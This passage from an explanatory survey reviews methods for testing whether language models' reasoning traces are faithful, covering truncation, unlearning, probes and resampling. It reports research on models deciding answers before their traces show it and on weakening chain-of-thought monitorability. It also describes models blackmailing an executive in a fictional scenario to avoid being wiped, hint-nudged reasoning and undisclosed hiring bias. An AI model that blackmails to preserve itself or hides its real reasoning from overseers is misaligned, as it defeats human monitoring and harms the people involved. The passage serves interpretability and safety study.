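On every task in the table, mistakes change more answers than cuts do, as one would expect, since a cut only removes evidence while a false sentence also points to a different answer. A model can also rely on a trace without benefiting much from it. On LogiQA the traces changed many answers but improved accuracy by only one point, and on HellaSwag they lowered it.

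The third test replaces the whole trace with dots. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a trace might help just by making the text longer, whatever its words are. Lanham and colleagues tried strings of dots up to the length of the longest trace for each question. Accuracy didn't rise on any task, and it fell slightly on two. Accuracy also changed little when another model paraphrased the traces, so the tested model seems to have used the content of the traces. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) instead replaces the trace with a single "..." because earlier work had found repeated filler less reliable. A single "..." provides almost no extra computation, so this version is closer to cutting the whole trace.

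Lanham and colleagues then compared models of different sizes by how often the answer with a full trace differed from the answer with none. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters gained little accuracy from reasoning. Sums of two to sixteen numbers gave cleaner evidence, because the researchers could set the difficulty directly. Larger models relied on the trace less, and each model relied on it less for easier sums. How much a trace matters therefore depends on how far the task exceeds what the model can do without one.

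The same holds for later models, with harder questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B at many points and made the models answer at each one. On a cleaned-up version of MMLU, both models usually gave their final answer from the beginning of the trace. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they started near chance and improved gradually as they saw more of the trace.

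*LIFT* (2025) scores truncation by probabilities rather than by changed answers. If $q$ is the question, $a$ the answer and $r_1,\dots,r_n$ the steps of the trace, the score for step $i$ is

$$s_i=\log p(a\mid q,r_1,\dots,r_n)-\log p(a\mid q,r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})$$

If the answer has a probability of 0.9 after the full trace and 0.3 when the trace stops just before step 4, step 4 scores $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. According to *LIFT*, one advantage of truncation is that the model never reads an unnatural or inconsistent step. The drawback is that the score measures the combined effect of step 4 and everything after it, so it can't isolate the effect of one step.

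### Why a cut may change nothing

Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 23 and writes "17 × 20 = 340. 17 × 3 = 51. So the product is 391. Let me check: 340 + 51 = 391." Someone deletes one of these sentences, and the model still answers 391. There are at least three possible reasons:

- **Decoration.** The model never used the sentence. It wrote "Let me check" but had already settled on 391.
- **Repetition.** The model used the content, but the same content appears elsewhere in the trace, as 391 does here.
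- **Unwritten work.** The model uses the sentence when it is there and does the calculation internally when it isn't.

A sentence can have a deletion score of zero because it is decoration, because it repeats content found elsewhere in the trace, or because the model can do the work it describes without writing it down. If the sentence is decoration, it is poor evidence of how the model reached its answer. If it is a repetition, its content mattered even though this copy didn't. In the third case, the sentence may describe exactly the calculation that the model would have done anyway. Studies since 2025 have tried to tell these cases apart by damaging more than one step, changing the model itself, or looking at its activations.

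### Damaging the context as well

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, allow for repetition by testing each step twice, once after the original trace and once after a damaged one. They damage a step by adding a small random number, between −3 and 3, to each figure in it. They stop the trace after the step, append "The final result is", and record the probability of the answer $y^*$ that the full trace leads to. Write $s$ for the step and $C$ for everything before it, with $s'$ and $C'$ for the damaged versions. Leaving out the question, which stays the same throughout, the true-thinking score is

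$$\text{TTS}(s)=\tfrac12\Bigl(\bigl|p(y^*\mid C,s)-p(y^*\mid C,s')\bigr|+\bigl|p(y^*\mid C',s)-p(y^*\mid C',s')\bigr|\Bigr)$$

For example, damaging a step after an intact context might lower the probability of the answer only from 0.95 to 0.94, because the earlier steps already contain the needed information. After a damaged context, the probability might be 0.60 with the step intact and 0.20 with it damaged. The step's score is the average of the two drops, (0.01 + 0.40)/2 = 0.205. A test that used only the intact context would have given the step a score of 0.01.

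Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is at most 0.005, an average change of half a percentage point. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. The other steps had some measurable effect, but far fewer steps pass a stricter threshold. In the traces of an older 7-billion-parameter model on problems from the AIME, a harder competition, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7.

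High-scoring and low-scoring steps are mixed within a trace, though later steps score higher on average. Most of the low-scoring steps are calculations, and some are checks. In one trace, a model calculates that the side of an octagon is about 4.14 inches. It then writes "Wait, but let me compute" and repeats the calculation with more decimal places. Every sentence of the check scores below 0.005.

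The scores do predict which steps a model can do without. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super's traces preserved most of its accuracy on MATH, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Zhao and colleagues also trained the smaller Nemotron3-Nano on 300 of its own traces with the lowest-scoring half removed. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88% while its traces shrank from 732 to 488 tokens on average. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but 66% is roughly the share that remains.)

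Still, a low score is weaker evidence that a step is decorative than the name suggests. If the model can solve the problem without the trace, the probability of the answer may stay near 1 in all four conditions, and every step will score close to zero. In one of the paper's examples, a model simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot *x* and then checks the result. Damaging the check changes the probability of the answer by less than a hundred-billionth, whether the context is intact or damaged. Shifts that small suggest that something else had already fixed the answer, and the problem is routine enough that the model could have solved it without the trace. The method can also miss repetition, because it damages only the numbers in the context and leaves intact any argument repeated in words.

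Zhao and colleagues have some evidence that the score reflects a real difference inside the models. They averaged the activations of high-scoring steps and subtracted the average for low-scoring steps. They then added the resulting vector to the activations of damaged steps that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had been ignoring. On one competition set, the model then followed the error in 55% of cases, compared with 4% for a random vector. The reverse test, which makes a model disregard a step that had misled it, is less convincing because random vectors also restored many right answers. For one model on AIME problems, they did so in 76.5% of cases, against 91.2% for the real vector.

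A step's position matters in other corruption tests too. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts single steps to find where in the trace they influence the prediction most, a point it calls the reasoning horizon. It tests only traces that end in the right answer, so its results may not apply to reasoning that leads to a wrong answer.

### Pruning predictable steps

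Scoring every step by damaging it takes a lot of computation. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, propose a shortcut that needs only the probabilities from when the model wrote the trace. For each token, they measure the model's uncertainty about what to write next by its entropy:

$$H=-\sum_w p(w)\log_2 p(w)$$

where $p(w)$ is the probability of writing token $w$ next. If one token is certain, the entropy is 0 bits, and if two are equally likely it is 1 bit. The entropy of a step is the sum over its tokens, or the average if steps of different lengths are to be compared fairly.

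The argument for this shortcut comes from information theory. Li and colleagues prove that what a step $S_j$ reveals about the answer $A$, beyond what all the other steps reveal, can't exceed its entropy:

$$I(S_j;A\mid \text{other steps})\le H(S_j\mid \text{earlier steps})$$

A step that the model was bound to write gives an ideal reader no new information, but language models aren't ideal readers. For example, having "17 × 23 = 391" in writing may save the model a calculation that it would get wrong, even though the result follows from the question. Many steps together can add information up to the sum of their entropies, which can be large even when each entropy is small.

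Li and colleagues used a skip marker to replace the lowest-entropy steps, then asked the model for the answer. On 50 mathematics questions, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 kept its full accuracy until more than 80% of the steps were gone. Accuracy began to fall at 40% when steps were removed at random, and immediately when the highest-entropy steps were removed. Removing the 80% of steps with the lowest entropy reduced accuracy from 63.74% to 62.17% on about 40,000 problems and from 48.39% to 47.31% on another 90,000. Some tests on competition problems showed larger losses. A 14-billion-parameter version fell from 65.52% to 58.62% on the 2024 AIME, but that exam has only 30 questions.

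*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) later re-tested entropy pruning on six models, using problems in mathematics, logic and science. Keeping the high-entropy sentences, as Li and colleagues do, was not significantly better than keeping sentences at random, and neither was keeping the low-entropy ones. With gpt-oss-20b on the 2025 AIME, when at least half of the trace was removed, random pruning kept 78–90% of the full accuracy, compared with 60–89% for keeping high-entropy sentences and 40–79% for keeping low-entropy ones.

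The two papers may conflict less than they seem to. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the 80% of steps with the lowest entropy contained only about 40% of the tokens. Randomly removing 40% of steps also removes about 40% of the tokens on average, and accuracy began to fall at that point. So both methods may have failed after removing about the same amount of text. The re-test makes the comparison fairer by fixing the number of tokens that remain. If this explanation is right, the 80% figure mostly reflects how many short steps a trace contains.

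The re-test also examined single tokens. In mathematics, keeping the low-entropy tokens worked better than keeping random ones, mainly because digits tend to have low entropy. But models did badly when given only the digits. They did much better when the experimenters also restored the activations that the digits had in the full trace. On the 2025 AIME problems, 10–20% of the tokens then recovered almost the full accuracy. An activation at a digit depends on everything the model has read up to that point, so it can carry much more information than the digit itself. The paper concludes that the useful information is spread across the whole trace, rather than concentrated in a few tokens that a simple rule could find.

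### Unlearning a step

Deleting a sentence from a trace doesn't remove the fact it states from the model. If the sentence is "Whales are mammals", the model can still use that fact because it is stored in its parameters. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, remove the fact from the model instead. They take one step from a trace and train the model to assign lower probability to its content words, changing only the parts of the network that seem to store facts. They then ask the original question again with no trace. If the answer changes, they conclude that the step described something the model had relied on.

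The unlearning experiments covered four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of multiple-choice questions. They used only questions that a model answered the same way with and without a trace. The share of steps that changed the answer when unlearned ranged from 8% (Phi-3 on StrategyQA) to 32% (Mistral-7B on OpenBookQA). The share of questions with at least one such step ranged from 22% to 71%.

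Training a model to forget one sentence could damage it in other ways, so Tutek and colleagues checked 20 unrelated questions from the same set each time. Between 0.5% and 5% of those answers changed, depending on the model and the questions. Side effects could therefore explain some of the changed answers in the main test, but probably not most of them. They also found that stronger unlearning changed more answers, with a correlation of about 0.93, and took this as a sign that the traces are generally faithful. That inference is weaker, because stronger unlearning also changed more of the unrelated answers in their trials, as it would if it were damaging the model.

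In 12 of 16 comparisons, unlearning identified more traces as influential than inserting mistakes did. But Tutek and colleagues' version of the mistake test replaces a sentence with a false one without having the model rewrite what follows, as the original test does, so the remaining sentences can contradict the mistake. In an example about whether the rapper Eminem would do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the false sentence describes him as "a talented mathematician", but the rest of the trace still discusses his lyrics and casts doubt on his ability to solve complex problems. A model that still answers "no" may have taken the whole trace into account.

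An unchanged answer after unlearning is also hard to interpret, because the training may have failed to remove the fact or the model may have reached the same answer another way. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their figures as lower bounds. The method suits facts better than arithmetic, so its results are hard to compare with those from studies of mathematical traces.

People don't reliably recognise the steps that matter by this measure. Fifteen volunteers rated how well 100 steps supported the model's answer, and their ratings correlated weakly (0.15) with how much the answer's probability fell after the model unlearned each step. Excluding the steps whose unlearning had made the model more confident raised the correlation to 0.27.

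### Reading the answer early

None of these methods shows when a model reaches its answer. To find out, Boppana and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to predict the final answer from any part of a trace. They compared the probe with the forced answers described earlier and with a text monitor, another language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that read the trace so far and reported whether it had reached an answer. If the probe can predict the answer long before the monitor reports one, the trace reads as if the model is still deciding, although the answer is already available in its activations. They call this performative reasoning.

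On the MMLU questions, the probe was far ahead of the monitor from the start. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces (41%), the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", that probability was already over 90% when the trace began, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times.

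Boppana and colleagues measured this over a whole dataset by comparing how quickly the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose along the trace. The difference between the two slopes is close to zero when the text reveals the answer at about the rate the model works it out. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on many hard questions GPT-OSS worked out the answer before its text revealed it. Smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 had less of the answer available at the start, consistent with the 2023 results on model size.

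Early-stopping studies measure how much of a trace comes after the answer is available, which isn't quite the share of steps that matter. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 when a probe reached 95% confidence, which cut 68% of its tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of its accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence cut 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy.

The model can still change its answer after the probe becomes confident. On a question about the output of a line of Python code, the probe became 90% confident in an answer that would be right for Python 2. At step 38 the model identified the code as Python 3, and both the trace and the probe switched to another answer. Such turning points (second thoughts, sudden realisations and changes of direction) were about twice as common per step in traces where the probe was less confident, which suggests that many of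 them reflect real uncertainty. But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent order between a turning point in the text and a shift in the probe, and the results depended on how many steps they allowed between the two.

A probe also shows only that the answer can be read from the activations, not that the model uses it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested this for a different choice, whether a model calls an external tool such as a search engine. A simple probe could predict the choice with high confidence before the model acted, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. They then pushed the activations towards the opposite choice, which changed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. When the behaviour changed, the trace often contained reasons for the new choice rather than objections to it.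 This is stronger evidence than a probe alone that the model uses the early signal, although the low end of the range includes many cases where that signal didn't determine the choice.

### Work that models don't write down

As models get better at solving problems internally, cutting a trace will change fewer answers, whatever the trace contains. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied what drives this ability in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They found that models reason better without a visible trace when they have lower perplexity, meaning that they predict ordinary text better after their initial training. Some changes in architecture also help. They also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's ability to control what its trace contains. They describe both abilities as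 imperfect stand-ins for how hard a model is to monitor, but expect monitoring through traces to get harder as models become more intelligent.

In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that perplexity and reasoning without a trace are strongly correlated, and asks all the leading labs to publish the relationship for their own models. If the post is right, the problem comes from the most basic goal of training, predicting text well, and developers can't avoid it just by leaving the traces alone.

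The role of architecture is less clear. draganover cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before writing each token and so allows more computation without more text. Another post, *astra is hard to monitor*, relays OpenAI's account that Astra is much better than its predecessor at working without a trace. OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater general capability, not to the looped design or any direct training pressure on the traces.

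A truncation test needs a control in which the model answers with no trace. If the model is already right 96% of the time without one, as Lanham and colleagues' model was on ARC Easy, even a trace that accurately describes its reasoning will score close to zero. The test is more informative on questions the model can't answer without a trace, and for the newest models those questions have to be much harder than the ones in the 2023 study.

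## Resampling the sentences of a reasoning trace

Deleting a sentence leaves a text that the model would probably never have written. Forcing an early answer leaves out whatever the sentence would have led the model to write later. Resampling avoids both problems because the model itself writes each continuation, starting just before the sentence and ending with a new answer.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) asked a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model noted that each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits and arrived at 20. The right answer is 19, because the first digit, 6, is 0110 in binary and leading zeros don't count. Then the model wrote that it could "calculate the value" in decimal instead. The conversion gave 419,430, which takes 19 binary digits. The share of continuations that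 reached 19 had been falling for several sentences, but it rose sharply after the sentence proposing the conversion. A test that forces an immediate answer misses this change, because the model hasn't yet done the calculation.

### Forking tokens

In an earlier study, *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) resampled single tokens. They had GPT-3.5 answer questions from seven tasks. At each position in a response, they took every token with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations from each. They weighted the resulting answers by the token probabilities, then looked for positions where the mix of answers changed abruptly, which they call forking tokens.

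In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The right answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until the model named Mia Sara, who was born in 1967, in its first step. From that token on, Sara had almost all the probability. Other forks were harder to explain. In one word problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

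A statistical test found at least one abrupt change in 63% of responses on a task about joining the last letters of names, 43% on MMLU and none on a coin-flip task. These percentages are rough because each task had only about 30 questions. The analysis took about a million tokens per response. Sentences are a more practical unit, because a trace has far fewer sentences than tokens and a reader can usually tell what each sentence is for.

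### From continuations to a score

Bogdan and colleagues score a sentence $S_i$ in four steps:

1. They cut the trace just before $S_i$ and sample 100 continuations. Each begins with some replacement sentence $T_i$ and ends in an answer.
2. They cut the trace just after $S_i$ and sample another 100. These also serve as the "before" set for the next sentence.
3. They discard continuations from the first set whose $T_i$ means much the same as $S_i$. To judge this, a small model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and $T_i$ counts as different if its similarity to $S_i$ is below 0.8, the median in their data.
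4. They compare the answers in the remaining continuations with the answers in the second set.

If $A$ is the answer when $S_i$ stays and $A'$ the answer when the model starts again from before it, the score, which they call counterfactual importance, is

$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\,\big\|\,p(A)\,\bigr],\qquad D_{\text{KL}}[P\,\|\,Q]=\sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

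The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

Here is an invented example. With the sentence in place, 80 of 100 continuations answer "19" and 20 answer "20". When the model starts again from before the sentence, 40 continuations begin with a paraphrase of it, and 32 of those reach 19. The other 60 begin differently, and only 18 of those reach 19. Among the 60, the shares are therefore 30% and 70%, and the score is

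$$0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.8}+0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.2}\approx 0.58$$

Without step 3, both shares would be 50% and the score would be only 0.22, because many of the "replacements" would be paraphrases of the original sentence.

The score has no sign. If the sentence had moved the share of right answers from 80% down to 30%, it would have scored 0.53, nearly as much as the helpful sentence. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, object to this, and also point out that shifts between two irrelevant wrong answers can inflate the score. They use a plain difference instead, which they call the advantage:

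$$\text{advantage}(S_i)=p(a\mid S_1,\dots,S_i)-p(a\mid S_1,\dots,S_{i-1})$$

where $a$ is the answer that the original trace gave. In the example, this is 80% − 50%, or 30 points.

The advantage doesn't use the similarity filter. When the preceding text almost determines the next sentence, few replacements differ enough to pass the filter, so a score that uses it is based on only a few continuations. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that such a score becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten.

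### Plans and doubts

Bogdan and colleagues chose ten problems from MATH that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one trace that ended in the right answer and one that didn't. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences. The researchers ignored everything after the point where over 98% of continuations gave the same answer. GPT-4o sorted the sentences by function. About a third were calculations and a fifth recalled facts. Planning made up about 15%, as did dealing with uncertainty, which included going back on an earlier step.

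Planning and uncertainty sentences had higher counterfactual importance than calculations and recalled facts. When the researchers instead forced an immediate answer after each sentence, calculations had the highest importance. A calculation often gives the model the number it needs for an answer, but once the model has a plan, it will usually reach that calculation anyway. The ordering was similar in an 8-billion-parameter model. Both models are small by current standards, and the problems were ones the model could easily have answered correctly or incorrectly.

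The same continuations show how one sentence affects another. Bogdan and colleagues compare how often a later sentence, or one like it, appears when an earlier sentence is kept and when it is replaced by something different. In a problem about the digits in page numbers, the sentence "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" made the model 32 percentage points more likely to go through its steps again.

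They checked these results against the model's internals in two ways. The first uses attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier tokens. Some heads, called receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences. Planning, uncertainty and self-checking sentences received the most attention from these heads, and calculations received little. The two measures disagree about self-checks, which had fairly low counterfactual importance. Across sentences, the attention scores correlated weakly with the resampled effects on later sentences (rank correlation 0.22).

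The other check blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. The correlation with the effects measured by resampling averaged 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. It was positive in 19 of the 20 traces.

Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial, given that resampling is noisy and the methods measure different things. The agreement is consistent, but a rank correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ranks, so neither check can confirm that a particular sentence matters. Both checks also concern effects on later sentences rather than on the final answer. Both have technical problems as well, because a sentence's position affects how much attention it gets, and blocking attention puts the model in a situation that did not occur in training.

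Removing receiver heads gives some causal evidence that they matter. When the 512 strongest receiver heads were removed, out of the model's 1,920 heads, accuracy on a set of MATH problems fell from 64% to 28%. It fell to 37% when the 512 removed were mostly other heads chosen at random from the same layers. With 256 heads removed, the difference was small (49% for receiver heads against 53% for the comparison set).

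### When a removed idea comes back

If a model replaces a sentence but makes the same point later, the original will seem unimportant. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) deal with this by removing the later versions too. After each resampling, they look for the new sentence most similar to the one they removed. If it is similar enough, they cut the trace there and resample again. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds before its idea stops reappearing.

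They then calculate importance as before, but use only continuations in which nothing like the original sentence appears at any later point:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i)=D_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A'\mid T_j\not\approx S_i\ \text{for all}\ j\ge i)\,\big\|\,p(A)\,\bigr]$$

The main test was a fictional scenario that other researchers had designed to provoke blackmail. A model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive, Kyle, will wipe it at five o'clock and that he is having an affair. Macar and colleagues collected 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, and sampled 100 continuations per sentence.

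Some of the traces contain alarming statements such as "My primary goal is survival." These were the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four rounds, and their importance was close to zero (0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove and had more effect. The ordinary score had differed little between types of sentence.

Macar and colleagues conclude that the survival statements probably rationalise the decision rather than cause it, though they don't claim to have settled whether the models have a drive for self-preservation. The prompt describes the threat in detail, so a model could respond to it without stating a survival goal. The result for plans should also be read with some caution. A trace that ends in blackmail will usually contain a sentence that plans it, so keeping only traces without such a sentence tends to select those that ended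 some other way. This raises the score of planning sentences whether or not they caused anything.

The same paper compares resampled sentences with inserted ones. The researchers tested whether a moment of doubt or an ethical question would stop the blackmail. They either inserted a sentence (handwritten, from another model, or from a different trace by the same model) or resampled until the model wrote a suitable one itself. Inserted sentences mostly barely changed the rate of blackmail. Resampled sentences changed it much more, in some cases eliminating blackmail.

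A language model keeps no record of having written a sentence apart from the text itself, so pasting in the same words at the same place would have the same effect as the model writing them. The difference between resampled and pasted sentences must therefore come from how well the wording fits the context. Immediately after the edit, the model continued as if the text had not been edited 11% of the time with resampled sentences and 25% to 28% of the time with pasted ones.

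The pattern changed on mathematics problems, where the model ignored 32% of resampled sentences but only 9% of handwritten ones. So inserted text can understate a trace's influence in some settings, but there is no general rule for correcting older results from tests with inserted mistakes.

### Noise, and how few steps matter

Sampling noise can make a sentence seem influential when it isn't. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right throughout a 144-sentence trace, so no sentence makes a difference. With 100 continuations per sentence, each measured success rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 7. About seven sentences would still seem to change the success rate by 14 points or more, purely by chance.

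In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) studied how the results change as the number of continuations grows. They used two 8-billion-parameter models and 100 multiple-choice questions, and generated nearly 1.8 billion tokens. With hundreds of continuations per position, most of the small fluctuations disappeared, leaving long stretches where the mix of answers barely changed, separated by a few forks where it changed sharply. The error shrank with the square root of the number of continuations, as pure sampling noise would.

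Given this pattern, finding the forks first and then pooling neighbouring positions between them can save work. The researchers estimate that pooling makes sampling about 15 times as efficient in the stable stretches, and about four times as efficient if accuracy at the forks must not suffer. Around the largest forks, pooling was slightly worse than using the raw data.

Du and colleagues used a similar method. They sampled 50 continuations per step from small Qwen3 models and called a step consequential if it probably changed the chance of reaching the original answer by more than 10 percentage points. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, about 2% of steps qualified with its long "thinking" mode turned off, and a smaller share did with it on.

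Their results only partly match those of *Thought Anchors*. In traces that reached the right answer, uncertainty sentences were among the most likely to be consequential. With thinking mode on, calculations were too, although they had scored low in the earlier study. The models, problems and scores all differ, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. Both studies found uncertainty sentences important, so that finding is better supported than the earlier one that calculations matter little.

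A step can also be necessary and still have an advantage of zero. Du and colleagues consider a model that evaluates a logical expression and gets it right wherever it restarts. The model may well need the step that works out the value of a subexpression, but resampling that step changes nothing because the model always works out the value again. The same is true of many calculations once the model has a plan. Resampling measures whether a step changed the course of the trace, not whether the model could have managed without it.

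Du and colleagues also found that in thinking mode, 61% of responses were more likely than not to end in the right answer at every step from the first onward, compared with 24% without it. The continuations include all the reasoning the model writes, so good odds at the first step show that the model can reliably work out the answer in writing, as a person might do long division on paper. They don't show that it has the answer already, so the researchers go too far when they say that such problems are effectively solved before the response begins.

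### Predicting importance without resampling

At 100 continuations per sentence, a 144-sentence trace needs 14,400 continuations. Macar and colleagues say the main limitation of the approach is the computation it requires, and they think it suits later analysis better than live monitoring. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* generates no new text, and the number of model runs it needs grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

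*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* (2026) trains small probes on a model's activations to predict the importance scores that resampling would give, which takes many orders of magnitude less compute. The paper also argues that because probes can predict the scores, the scores probably reflect something real in the model's computation. The probes' success is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because Bogdan and colleagues found that a simple classifier could identify a sentence's type from activations fairly well. If plans tend to be important, a probe could do better than chance just by recognising plans.

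In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) compared probes with readers of the text. They defined importance by deletion rather than resampling. For each mathematics problem that a model could solve only with a trace, they removed steps one at a time as long as the model still reached the right answer and the remaining text stayed reasonably probable. They counted the remaining steps, 18% to 31% of the part they analysed, as important.

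Probes distinguished these steps from removable ones with at least 80% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They used activations at the step itself, before the model had written anything that used it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the text, reached at most 60%. The probes had the advantage of training on labelled examples, while Gemini was given none. The labels also favoured the probes because they came from a procedure that used the model's internal signals, although the researchers repeated the test with other labels as a control. The researchers also left some steps unlabelled, including those they removed late in the procedure, which may have made the task easier.

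Probes worked just as well on the activations of a different model that had only read the trace. This suggests that a reader with the right training can get the information from the text alone.

Du and colleagues trained readers of the text to identify consequential steps. In traces with wrong answers, 55% to 60% of the steps that the best readers ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, close to the most that the noisy labels allow. In traces with right answers, only 8% to 16% were, although the labels would have allowed 72%. Some of the success on wrong answers may come from steps that state the final answer, which are easy to recognise. The two studies are hard to reconcile because a step that can't be deleted doesn't always change the course of the trace, and because finding 2% of steps is much harder than sorting a balanced set.

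It is hard to tell by reading a trace which sentences affect the answer. In one geometry problem, a model wrote that it might have made a mistake in setting up the problem, and this had no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer. Later it wrote that it might have placed point A wrongly. That raised the chance from about 52% to 94%, because the point's coordinates did contain a sign error. A reader who didn't already know about the error would have little reason to treat the two sentences differently.

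*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* uses probes to stop reasoning early, as Boppana and colleagues did, and shortens traces by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy.

### Steering without describing

A sentence can change a model's answer without explaining how the model computed it. In the binary-digits problem, the sentence proposing to convert the number to decimal was the most important, but it doesn't explain why 19 is right. In one continuation sampled from the same point, the model instead wrote that 6 is 0110 in binary. That fact explains why the answer is 19 and not 20, yet this continuation ended in a wrong answer.

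Macar and colleagues studied a harder case, in which something outside the trace biases every part of it. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They picked 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they removed the hint from the question, gave the model the first few sentences of the trace, and let it continue.

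The more of the trace the model received, the more often it chose the hinted answer. The effect usually built up gradually rather than coming from a single sentence. Hinted traces also contained the word "Wait" 30% less often, which suggests that the model backtracked less. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. Each sentence may be reasonable on its own, but the hint has influenced which sentences the model chose, so a search for one important false sentence would probably find nothing.

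The results differ when the hint is left in place. Du and colleagues asked a small Qwen3 model to judge personal disputes, with and without a suggested verdict. Without the suggestion, 58% of traces had at least one consequential step. With it, only 15% did, because the model was likely to agree with the suggestion from the start. This is compatible with the earlier result, although the two come from different models and tasks. Biased text can sway a model that hasn't seen the hint, but it adds little when the model is already following the hint.

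Macar and colleagues also used resampling to study hiring decisions by Qwen3-8B. The model read a résumé for a mid-level IT job and decided whether to interview the candidate. Only the name varied, to suggest a Black or white man or woman. The researchers grouped similar sentences from many traces and measured how much each group changed the chance of an interview. For one résumé, "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance by 7.5 points, perhaps because an interview requires less of a candidate than a job offer does. For another, a remark that the candidate was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points.

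The model wrote some of these sentences more often for one name than for another. A separate regression compared names suggesting a Black woman with names suggesting a white man. On average, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect, although the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. The traces almost never cite ethnicity or gender as a reason. Resampling can show that the remark about languages hurt a candidate's chances, but showing that the name affected how often the model made such remarks required changing the name.

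## Changing the input and checking what the explanation mentions

An experimenter can test a model's explanation of a hiring decision by changing the candidate's name. If the decision changes, the name affected it, and the experimenter checks whether the explanation mentions the name. The experimenter doesn't edit the explanation, so the model never has to read damaged text. The method works on both reasoning traces and rationales.

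### Inserting a word

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) add words to a question until the model's answer changes. The new explanation fails the test if it contains none of the added words. In one example, a model read about a man in a black suit playing with a symphony, and judged that this neither supports nor contradicts "A tall person in a suit". When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit", the model switched to "contradiction". Its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't include "blue".

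Atanasova and colleagues tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs, as well as words from a second model trained to find insertions that change the answer. Using both kinds of insertion on small T5 models, they found failures on up to 37% of e-SNLI questions and up to 59% of CoS-E questions. These figures don't estimate how often rationales fail in ordinary use, because the method searches for failures and would probably find more with more attempts. An inserted word may also act indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to another part of the question. They still expect the rationale to mention the word, since adding it changed the answer.

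A model can pass this test by copying the whole question into every rationale, as Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Probabilities Also Matter*. Here is an invented example with four inserted words, two of which change the answer:

| Inserted word | Shift in answer probabilities | Answer changes? | Selective rationale | Rationale that repeats the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
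| A | 0.8 | yes | mentions it | mentions it |
| B | 0.6 | yes | mentions it | mentions it |
| C | 0.1 | no | leaves it out | mentions it |
| D | 0.1 | no | leaves it out | mentions it |

Both kinds of rationale mention A and B, so both get a perfect score on the insertion test. But a reader of the copied question can't tell that A and B mattered and C and D didn't.

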